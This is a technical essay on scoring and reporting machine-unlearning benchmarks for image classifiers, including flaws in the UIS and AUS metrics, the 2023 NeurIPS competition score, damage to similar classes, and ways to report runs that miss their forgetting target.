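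SCRUB and NegGrad show a weakness of AUS. They get the same score, although SCRUB reduced accuracy to about 55% on both sets and NegGrad kept 64% on the test set. AUS counts SCRUB's loss only once because its two accuracies still match, whereas UIS counts it twice because both are far below 82%.

### UIS when the forget set is a class

The formula for UIS can't be right for class-wise forgetting as printed, because it sets the original model's test accuracy as the target for the forget set. SCRUB removed an ImageNet class almost perfectly, with 0.53% unlearn accuracy and 69.42% test accuracy. The printed formula gives

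$$\frac12 \left( \frac{69.76 - 69.42}{69.76} + \frac{69.76 - 0.53}{69.76} \right) \approx 0.50 .$$

By the same formula the original model, which had forgotten nothing, would get a better score of 0.16. But the paper's table gives SCRUB a score of 0.006. That value results from replacing the target in the second fraction with 0:

$$\frac12 \left( \frac{69.76 - 69.42}{69.76} + \frac{0.53}{69.76} \right) \approx 0.006 .$$

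Shamsian and colleagues evidently used this version without printing it, since their other class-wise results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit it too.

The first fraction causes a different problem when the test set includes the forgotten class, since test accuracy then has to fall. The paper gives no UIS for the retrained model, but its published accuracies are enough to calculate one. On CIFAR-10 it has 74.22% test accuracy and 0% unlearn accuracy, so its score would be

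$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{81.97 - 74.22}{81.97} \approx 0.047 .$$

OrthoGrad's published score is 0.042. The reference for correct forgetting would therefore lose to a method that tries to approximate it.

This offset is easy to predict. Suppose a method removes $k$ of $K$ equally large classes, the original model was equally accurate on all of them, and accuracy on the remaining classes doesn't change. Test accuracy then falls by the fraction $k/K$, and UIS is $k/(2K)$. For one CIFAR-10 class, UIS is 0.05, so both 0.042 and 0.047 are slightly better than perfect preservation. For one ImageNet class, it is 0.0005, which hardly matters.

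For forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes, the offset would be 0.15. Shamsian and colleagues tested that case and reported scores on both the whole test set and the test images of the seven remaining classes. OrthoGrad gets 0.139 on the whole set and 0.014 on the remaining classes, while GDR-GMA gets 0.155 and 0.024. The ranking is the same, but nearly all of each whole-set score comes from the classes the models were supposed to forget. Splitting the test set avoids this problem, as would using the retrained model's test accuracy in the first fraction.

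### The score of the 2023 competition

The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did use the retrained model. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the design and results. The starting point was a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, and the task was to remove the images of some of the people. This is neither of the two standard tasks, since one person's photographs belong together but don't form a class. There were 1,121 teams, and their methods had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. The final score was

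$$\text{Score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{A_R(\theta')}{A_R(\theta_R)} \times \frac{A_T(\theta')}{A_T(\theta_R)} ,$$

where $A_R$ is accuracy on the retain set and $\mathcal{F}$ measures the quality of forgetting.

Because the score is a product, good forgetting can't make up for low accuracy. For the gradient-ascent model at the start of this section, the two fractions would be about 0.19 and 0.21, with the model retrained on all the remaining data as the reference. Multiplying by them would reduce even a perfect forgetting score to about 4% of its value. Removing a class lowers the accuracy of both the unlearned and retrained models, so dividing by the retrained model's accuracy also removes the offset that affects UIS.

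To calculate $\mathcal{F}$, the organisers produced many unlearned models and many retrained ones. For each forget image they recorded how confident every model was in the correct label, then looked for the cut-offs that best separated the two groups of models. If the best rule mistakes a share $a$ of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share $b$ the other way round, then

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{ \log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a} \right\}$$

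estimates the $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of approximate unlearning. An image earns half as many points for every increase of 0.5 in $\hat\varepsilon$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the average over the forget set. With $\delta = 0$, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time in both directions gives 0.41, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives 2.2. The second image would earn a sixteenth as many points as the first.

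Triantafillou and colleagues later compared seven of the best entries with existing methods such as SCRUB and SalUn, and several entries scored higher. Most of the entries first damage the network deliberately, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repair it by training on the retain set. The entry that forgot best removed 99% of the weights, and its score also fell the most when accuracy was taken into account. As Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, the competitors designed their methods to do well on this score, while the older methods may have had other aims. On a second dataset, with little or no new tuning, only some of the entries still beat the older methods.

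They also found that accuracy on the forget set couldn't replace $\mathcal{F}$, because several methods were about equally far from the retrained model's accuracy but had very different values of $\mathcal{F}$. This is a problem for UIS, AUS and the average gap, which all measure forgetting mainly through accuracy on the forget set.

This evaluation requires a lot of computation. The most thorough version used 1,024 original models and 1,024 retrained ones for each estimate and repeated this 20 times, for a total of 20,480 models of each kind. Versions that reused models needed less computation and ranked the methods in the same order, except for the one that needed the least. That version starts every unlearning run from a single original model, and it underestimated one of the leading methods. The organisers had used it in the competition.

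### Damage to nearby classes

Floors and combined scores rely on averages over many classes, but the harm from unlearning is often concentrated in a few. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that removing one class also weakened performance on visually similar classes, most of all the nearest one. Dolgova and Stich saw the same pattern after using gradient ascent or random labels to remove the digit 9 from an MNIST model. The more similar a digit was to 9 in the network's features, the more accuracy it lost compared with retraining.

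They explain this with a simple case: a linear model that predicts $x \cdot \theta$ and unlearns one example $x_f$ by gradient ascent on its squared error. If $r_f$ is the model's error on that example and $r_q$ its error on some other example $x_q$, one step of size $\eta$ changes them to

$$r_f \leftarrow \big(1 + 2\eta \lVert x_f \rVert^2\big)\, r_f , \qquad r_q \leftarrow r_q + 2\eta\, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle\, r_f .$$

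Each step increases the error on the forgotten example $x_f$ and shifts the error on the other example $x_q$ in proportion to its overlap with $x_f$. After several steps, the expected extra squared error on $x_q$ compared with retraining is approximately proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$, so examples with no overlap are unaffected.

Training on the retained images may not repair this. For random labels in an idealised classifier, Dolgova and Stich prove that such training restores the retrained model's predictions on the retained images, but not on new images that overlap with the forget set. A limit on the retained-image loss would not detect that damage.

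Their main experiment removes half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100. One of the methods, Influence Unlearning, uses derivatives to estimate how the parameters would have differed without the removed images. Local Teacher Distillation is their own. Some of the results, with accuracies in percent:

| Method | Average gap, points | Test accuracy, all classes | Remaining couch training images | Couch test images |
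|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 2.4 | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 |
| Influence Unlearning | 6.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.7 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 12.2 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 67.6 | 95.2 | 58.6 |

Influence Unlearning has the second-smallest average gap, and its overall test accuracy is only 0.6 points below the retrained model's. But the model it produces recognises only 32.0% of the couches in the test set, compared with 49.6% after retraining, and no longer recognises a quarter of the couch pictures it was supposed to keep. Unlearning with random labels has nearly twice the average gap, but its accuracy on test-set couches is almost the same as the retrained model's.

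This barely shows in overall accuracy because couches make up only 100 of the 10,000 test images. A fall of 17.6 points on couches lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. If the model stopped recognising couches completely, overall accuracy would fall by half a point, so a floor set one point below the retrained model's accuracy would allow it.

Local Teacher Distillation is meant to prevent the damage by giving the forget images labels that are closer than random ones to what a retrained model would predict. These labels are the predictions of a small network trained on the retained images most similar to the forget set. The method took under four minutes, compared with 26 for retraining, and had the smallest average gap both overall and on couches alone. Its accuracy on couches in the test set was still 6.6 points lower than the retrained model's, although a difference of that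 size could be partly chance with 100 images.

A separate floor for each class would catch the larger failures if it allowed for noise. The retrained models' accuracy on couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so a floor about ten points below their average would rarely reject a correctly retrained model. Influence Unlearning and gradient ascent would both fall more than seven points below this floor.

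## Reporting runs that miss the target within the epoch budget

A run with a stopping rule can end when accuracy on the forget set reaches its target or when the run uses up its epoch budget. When a method doesn't reach the target within 30 epochs, Shamsian and colleagues report its results after the last epoch. Their tables list these results alongside those of successful runs without marking which are which.

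Cotogni and colleagues were more open about one such case. To find out what DUCK's forgetting loss contributes, they removed it and used only ordinary training on the retain set. They state that none of these runs met the stopping condition, so each ran for the full ten epochs plus the two recovery epochs. On random CIFAR-100 images, unlearn accuracy ended at 98.9%, far above the target of 77.2%, and the run took 318 seconds, compared with 95 for the complete method. Failed runs tend to take longer because they always use the whole epoch budget.

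### Three treatments of one method

SSD, which shrinks the parameters tied to the forget set, fails on random images in several experiments by Shamsian and colleagues, who report these failures inconsistently in their tables. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 retained images, SSD left unlearn accuracy (96.1%) and test accuracy (82.0%) unchanged. The table lists these numbers and gives SSD a combined score like any other method.

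When the retain set consisted of ImageNet pictures instead, SSD again forgot none of the random images. This time the table has dashes, and the text explains that SSD achieved no unlearning even after tuning. SSD also failed at class-wise forgetting, but for that task the same row gives an unlearn accuracy of 96.6%, barely below the original model's 97.3%.

In the experiment with all the remaining CIFAR-10 images, SSD has identical averages for both tasks, including an unlearn accuracy of 25.35% and a test accuracy of 74.23%. The standard deviations always differ by a factor of about 1.22. This is $\sqrt{3/2}$, the ratio between the two common formulas for the standard deviation of three values, which divide by two and by three. The SSD row therefore seems to contain the same results twice, probably the class-wise ones, since a model that still classifies 74% of new images correctly would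 be unlikely to misclassify three quarters of a random sample of its training images. How SSD did on random-data forgetting in that experiment is unknown.

Dashes alone are not a good solution either, because a dash can mean that the method failed, that the program crashed or that nobody ran the method. Cotogni and colleagues also have unexplained dashes in their tables for SSD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. A dash also takes the method out of the ranking, whereas a number from the last epoch keeps it in.

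### When doing nothing scores better than reaching the target

Including failed runs in the ranking is a real problem on random ImageNet images. The target for the ResNet-18 is 69.76%, so with the half-point tolerance a run succeeds at 70.26% or below. The table below sorts the methods of Shamsian and colleagues by the combined score UIS, which averages the loss of test accuracy and the distance from the target (lower is better). They leave the original model's score blank, so the value here is calculated from its accuracies. The fourth column shows whether each method succeeds, based on its average.

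| Model | Forget set, % | Test set, % | Reached the target | UIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoGrad | 69.95 | 67.59 | yes | 0.016 |
| GDR-GMA | 67.35 | 66.98 | yes | 0.037 |
| NegGrad | 69.94 | 62.50 | yes | 0.053 |
| SSD | 76.28 | 67.14 | no | 0.065 |
| NegGrad+ | 78.98 | 69.74 | no | 0.066 |
| Fisher noise | 78.85 | 69.59 | no | 0.066 |
| Influence noise | 78.98 | 69.74 | no | 0.066 |
| Original, untouched | 79.04 | 69.76 | no | 0.067 |
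| SCRUB | 78.86 | 69.47 | no | 0.067 |
| DUCK | 67.22 | 61.87 | yes | 0.074 |
| SCAR | 64.41 | 61.20 | yes | 0.100 |

Five methods missed the target, and all five rank above DUCK and SCAR, which reached it. Four of the five left unlearn accuracy within 0.2 points of where it started. (The two noise methods perturb the network's parameters, using different estimates of which parameters matter.)

The formula makes this easy to predict. Let $A$ be the original model's test accuracy and $g$ the gap between its accuracies on the forget set and the test set. An untouched model loses no test accuracy and is $g$ points from the target, while a method that lands exactly on the target and loses $L$ points of test accuracy has only that loss. Their scores are

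$$\mathrm{UIS}_{\text{untouched}} = \frac{g}{2A}, \qquad \mathrm{UIS}_{\text{on target}} = \frac{L}{2A} .$$

Leaving the model unchanged therefore scores better whenever $L > g$. Here $g$ is 9.3 points. DUCK lost 7.9 points of test accuracy and ended 2.5 points below the target, for a total of 10.4 points.

It makes more sense to compare the five successful methods with each other and list the other five separately than to use this order. The owner of a product may well prefer an intact model to one that has lost eight points, but the owner already has that intact model, and the people who asked for deletion have received nothing.

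The score AUS has the same weakness. In Cotogni and colleagues' experiments on random CIFAR-10 images, NegGrad reached the target but scored 0.841, below the untouched model's 0.900 (higher is better). Class-wise forgetting carries much less risk of confusion, because the untouched model's accuracy on the forgotten class is far from the target. On ImageNet, the untouched model's UIS would be about 0.66, while every method that removed the class scored 0.06 or less. Printing the untouched model's score in each table would show readers which results are no better than doing nothing.

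### What can be worked out from an average

Shamsian and colleagues average over three forget sets, so a single reported figure can combine successes and failures. When SCRUB was used to remove a class from the vision transformer, unlearn accuracy averaged 45.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.8 points over three classes.

SCRUB reached the 1% target on at most one of the three classes, because with two successes the reported average would require an accuracy above 135% on the third. It may not have reached the target on any class. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by three, the results could be 0.5%, 43.9% and 93.0%, with one success, or 10.0%, 29.4% and 98.1%, with none. If it was calculated by dividing by two, no class can have ended below 2.2%, so SCRUB failed on all three.

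Without the individual results, readers also can't tell which class was the easiest to forget, or whether accuracy was still falling when the budget ran out. The average test accuracy of 75.8% is hard to use because it combines results from models that forgot different amounts.

When a method works, its average can be enough to show that every run succeeded. OrthoGrad's unlearn accuracy on the same three classes averages 0.10%, and since accuracy can't be negative, no class can have ended above 0.3%. In random-data forgetting, an average below the target is weaker evidence that every run succeeded, because a run that ends far below the target can offset one that missed it.

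Averages don't help when every setting of a method fails. In the speech experiments, SCRUB either failed to forget or ruined the model, so the researchers had to choose which failure to put in their table. They chose a model that gets every word wrong for every speaker. The other choice would have made SCRUB look harmless but ineffective. Both outcomes are described in the text, but a reader who looks only at the table would see just one.

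### Better ways to report a miss

People who benchmark optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function, have the same problem. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, distinguish two designs. A fixed-budget design stops every run after the same amount of time and compares the quality reached, while a fixed-target design compares the time needed to reach the same quality. They prefer the fixed target because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning and "half the remaining error" often does not.

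The unlearning tables mix the two designs. They report the test accuracy at a fixed level of forgetting for a successful run, and the model's accuracies when the epoch budget ran out for a failed one. Hansen and colleagues accept the final value of a failed run only as a basis for ranking. Even ranking is difficult in unlearning, because each result consists of two numbers and a run that has hardly begun to forget will usually have the higher test accuracy.

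The smallest change would be to keep the last-epoch numbers and mark each failure, with the number of successful runs beside it. This fits into existing tables, but the last epoch is still an arbitrary choice, especially if the model had started to collapse by then.

Another option is to go back to the best saved model that respects a test-accuracy floor. If $a^*$ is the target and $c$ the loss of accuracy that the user tolerates, one reports the model from epoch

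$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \,:\, A_T(\theta_t) \,\ge\, A_T(\theta_o) - c} \big| A_F(\theta_t) - a^* \big| .$$

Another option is to report the epoch that forgets the most while accuracy stays above a set floor. Unlike reporting the last epoch, this measures how much a method can forget with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The epoch needs to be chosen on a validation set, or the reported test accuracy will be slightly too high. This rule always gives a result, because the original model meets any floor, so runs that miss the forgetting target still need to be marked as failures.

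A curve of test accuracy against unlearn accuracy, with one point per epoch, shows whether a method has stalled or is still moving towards the target. It also lets readers apply their own target and floor. Shamsian and colleagues plot such curves for one experiment, in which they unlearn random CIFAR-10 images and use ImageNet pictures as the retain set. The drawback is space, since ten methods on two tasks and three datasets would need sixty curves.

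Success rates are compact, but they need a strict definition and enough runs. A run should count as a success only if a single model meets both the target and the floor. Otherwise, NegGrad would count as a success on random images with the vision transformer, even though test accuracy fell to 21%.

With three runs per method, even the largest possible difference is weak evidence. If two methods were equally reliable and three of their six runs succeeded, all three successes would still belong to the same method one time in ten. With four runs each and four successes in total, the figure drops to about 3%. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15.

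*Deep Unlearn* reports failures in a separate "Failed" group for methods that don't produce usable models. A method that adds noise based on Fisher information is in this group for all nine combinations of dataset and network. However, the paper's definition of the group is inconsistent. In the text, a method fails if it produces fewer than ten usable models from ten starting points, but in the table's caption, it fails only if it produces none.

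### Time to target when some runs never get there

Take an invented example. Somebody runs a method five times on the same forget set, with a cap of 30 epochs. Three runs reach the target, after 4, 6 and 9 epochs, and the other two use all 30 epochs without reaching it. There are several ways to summarise this:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3/5 | 60% |
| Average of the successful runs | 19/3 | 6.3 epochs |
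| Median, with failures above 30 | middle value of five | 9 epochs |
| Average, failures counted as 30 | (19 + 60)/5 | 15.8 epochs |
| Average, failures counted as 60 | (19 + 120)/5 | 27.8 epochs |
| Average, failures counted as 300 | (19 + 600)/5 | 123.8 epochs |
| Expected running time | (19 + 60)/3 | 26.3 epochs |

The average of the successful runs is the most misleading, because failing on difficult cases improves a method's score. The median has a similar problem, since it would be 9 whether the two failures needed 31 epochs or would never have succeeded. In *ParamILS* (2014), a work on automatic algorithm tuning, settings chosen for a low median running time timed out on a large share of the problems, though always fewer than half, while settings chosen for a low average did well overall.

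The next three rows are *penalised averages*. *ParamILS* defines this measure as the average running time with each failure counted as $p$ times the cap, where $p$ is at least 1. Choosing $p$ is difficult because it can change which method looks faster. A second method that always reaches the target after exactly 20 epochs would look slower than the first with $p = 1$ (20 against 15.8) but faster with $p = 2$ (20 against 27.8). *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) deals with this by reporting results for $p = 1$, 2 and 10 side by side. The three approaches it compares ranked in the same order each time.

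Penalised averages also depend on the cap, so a value from an experiment with a cap of 10 epochs is not comparable with one from an experiment with a cap of 30. For the same reason, *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) rescales these averages before comparing results across sets of problems.

The *expected running time* needs no penalty factor. It is the total effort in all runs, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) writes it in a form that shows the cost of failures separately. For $r$ runs with a cap of $B$, of which $s$ succeed after $\bar t$ epochs on average,

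$$\mathrm{ERT} = \frac{r - s}{s}\, B + \bar t = \frac{2}{3} \times 30 + \frac{19}{3} = \frac{79}{3} \approx 26.3 .$$

It estimates how long a user would need to reach the target if they restarted from the original model after every failure. At a success rate of 60%, a user would average two thirds of a failure before each success. These failures take an average of 20 epochs, and the successful run adds 6.3.

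The cap strongly affects this measure too. With a limit of ten epochs, the same three runs would have succeeded and the expected running time would halve to $(19 + 20)/3 = 13$ epochs. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out this sensitivity to the stopping condition and notes that the measure doesn't exist if every run fails. It could not be used for SSD on random CIFAR-10 images, for example. Hansen and colleagues add that the estimate tends to be too pessimistic if the experimenter imposed the cap and fewer than half the runs succeed.

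A more basic problem is that restarting helps only if the new run has a fresh chance of success. This is plausible if a run failed because of an unlucky order of the training batches. But the three runs in the unlearning tables use three different forget sets. If SCRUB can't remove a particular class, restarting it on the same class may fail every time, and removing a different class wouldn't satisfy the request. Hansen and colleagues do pool different versions of a problem, assuming they are about equally hard. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls this "very questionable" and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version. For class-wise forgetting, that would mean five to ten runs per class.

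One can also treat failed runs as *censored data*, meaning observations that were cut off before the outcome occurred. We know only that the two failed runs needed more than 30 epochs. Survival analysis, developed for studies where some patients are still alive at the end, handles this kind of data. In the example, the share of runs still above the target is 80% after four epochs, 60% after six and 40% from the ninth to the thirtieth. The data don't cover later epochs. *Run2Survive* (2020) applies survival analysis to choosing between algorithms and compares it with three simpler treatments: dropping the failed runs, counting them at the cap, and counting them at ten times the cap. On the five invented runs, these simpler treatments give averages of 6.3, 15.8 and 123.8 epochs.

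A survival curve is probably the best summary when there are many runs. With only five, the raw list "4, 6, 9, >30, >30" is shorter and keeps all the information.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for methods of training neural networks, has the strictest rule. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), a run that misses the target within the maximum time receives an infinite training time. To combine results from many tasks, the benchmark uses *performance profiles*. If $t_{a,w}$ is the time that method $a$ needs on task $w$, and $W$ is the set of tasks, the profile is

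$$\rho_a(\tau) = \frac{1}{|W|}\, \Big| \big\{ w \in W : t_{a,w} \text{ is finite and } t_{a,w} \le \tau \min_b t_{b,w} \big\} \Big| ,$$

the share of tasks on which method $a$ succeeds within $\tau$ times the fastest method's time. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that 1 means fastest everywhere. As *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) notes, a method gets no credit for a task on which it never reaches the target. Applied to unlearning, this rule would put all five failures on random ImageNet images at zero for that task, below DUCK and SCAR.

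With this kind of score, a near miss counts the same as no progress. The score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison, because each method is measured against the fastest one. Papers would still have to report the accuracies alongside it.

### What makes a budget fair

Whether a run fails depends partly on how much training fits in the budget. A thirty-epoch budget allows far fewer steps when the forget set is one class than when it is 5,000 random images, as the section on ranking showed. The computation per step also varies. A step of OrthoGrad on the vision transformer takes 29.8 trillion arithmetic operations if it updates the whole network, and 17.7 trillion if it trains only small added matrices, as Shamsian and colleagues do in the full method.

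Wall-clock time is closer to what a user cares about, but only among runs that succeed, so a reader who saw running times without success rates would choose the wrong methods. On random ImageNet images with the vision transformer, the three fastest methods, SSD (623 seconds), the influence method (778) and SCRUB (927), all missed the target. The fastest method that reached it without destroying the model was GDR-GMA, which took 1,105 seconds. OrthoGrad took 2,657.

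Measured times also depend on the hardware and the quality of the code, so Hansen and colleagues count function evaluations instead of seconds. AlgoPerf measures seconds on identical machines, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) also checks how its ranking changes when steps replace seconds and when the targets are less demanding. An unlearning benchmark could do both checks with almost no extra work if it saved the accuracies after every epoch.

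Some methods, such as SSD, edit the network only once, so they have no epochs to count. If unlearn accuracy is still too high after SSD's edit, running it longer won't help, and the user has to try again with a lower threshold. For such a method, the closest equivalent to an epoch budget is a limit on the number of thresholds the user may try. A one-step method can still be slow. The Fisher method adds its noise once, but it took over 12 hours on the random images, longer than any other method.

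This makes the allowance for tuning part of the budget. Shamsian and colleagues searched three settings for SCAR, eight for NegGrad, 16 for OrthoGrad and 72 for SSD, taking SCAR's other settings from the original paper. Search size doesn't explain every miss, since SSD had the largest search and still failed on random images. But a miss after trying three settings is weaker evidence against a method than a miss after trying 72. AlgoPerf separates methods that tune themselves from methods that need outside tuning, but this takes a lot of compute. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that scoring one entry on an eight-GPU machine took about 1,850 hours for self-tuning methods and 3,470 for those tuned from outside.

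The NeurIPS competition limited entries to roughly 20% of the retraining time. In practice, Triantafillou and colleagues accepted an entry only if it could process 512 models within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per model. The limit applies equally to methods that work in epochs and methods that work in one step, and it excludes methods that succeed only because they come close to retraining. Khalil and colleagues completely erased a CIFAR-10 class with a fine-tuning run that used 22% of the compute for retraining, so that run would probably have been slightly too slow.

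A time limit doesn't determine how much to tune each method. When Triantafillou and colleagues moved the competition's methods to a dataset of handwritten characters, they tried three values for each of three settings. They found no good values in that grid for the method of the first-placed team, fanchuan. They warn that more extensive tuning could change the ranking, so this result shows that the method is hard to transfer, but it may still work on the new data.

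A budget should also be large enough for at least one method to reach the target. To ensure this, AlgoPerf based its targets on the best results from four existing algorithms, each run for 200 trials per task with three quarters of the time that entrants would have. In unlearning, the target comes from the original model's accuracy, and nobody checks beforehand whether any method can reach it in time. If every method in a table misses the target, the problem is probably the budget or the target itself.

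### A reporting template

The template below uses published figures from Shamsian and colleagues for forgetting one ImageNet class with the vision transformer. Every method runs once on each of three classes, with a forget set of up to 1,300 images, 10,000 retained images and at most 30 epochs to bring forget-set accuracy below 1%. The original model scores 98.1% on the forget set and 81.06% on the test set. The paper sets no floor for test accuracy, so the template assumes 79.06%, two points below the original. This floor can apply to the whole test set because only one ImageNet class is removed.

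The numbers of successful runs are deduced from the averages. A file with one line per run, giving both accuracies after every epoch, would make these deductions unnecessary and fill most of the gaps.

| Item | OrthoGrad | SSD | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried in tuning | 16 | 72 | 12 |
| Runs that reached the target | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 or 1 of 3 |
| Runs that also respected the floor | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 or 1 of 3 |
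| Epochs to target, each run | not published | does not apply | not published |
| Final unlearn accuracy, % (standard deviation) | 0.10 (0.14) | 0.00 (0.00) | 45.82 (37.8) |
| Final test accuracy, % (standard deviation) | 80.73 (0.05) | 80.90 (0.03) | 75.81 (4.13) |
| Wall-clock time, seconds | 1,239 | 643 | 819 |
| Share of retraining time | not published | not published | not published |
| UIS (untouched model: 0.605) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.314 |
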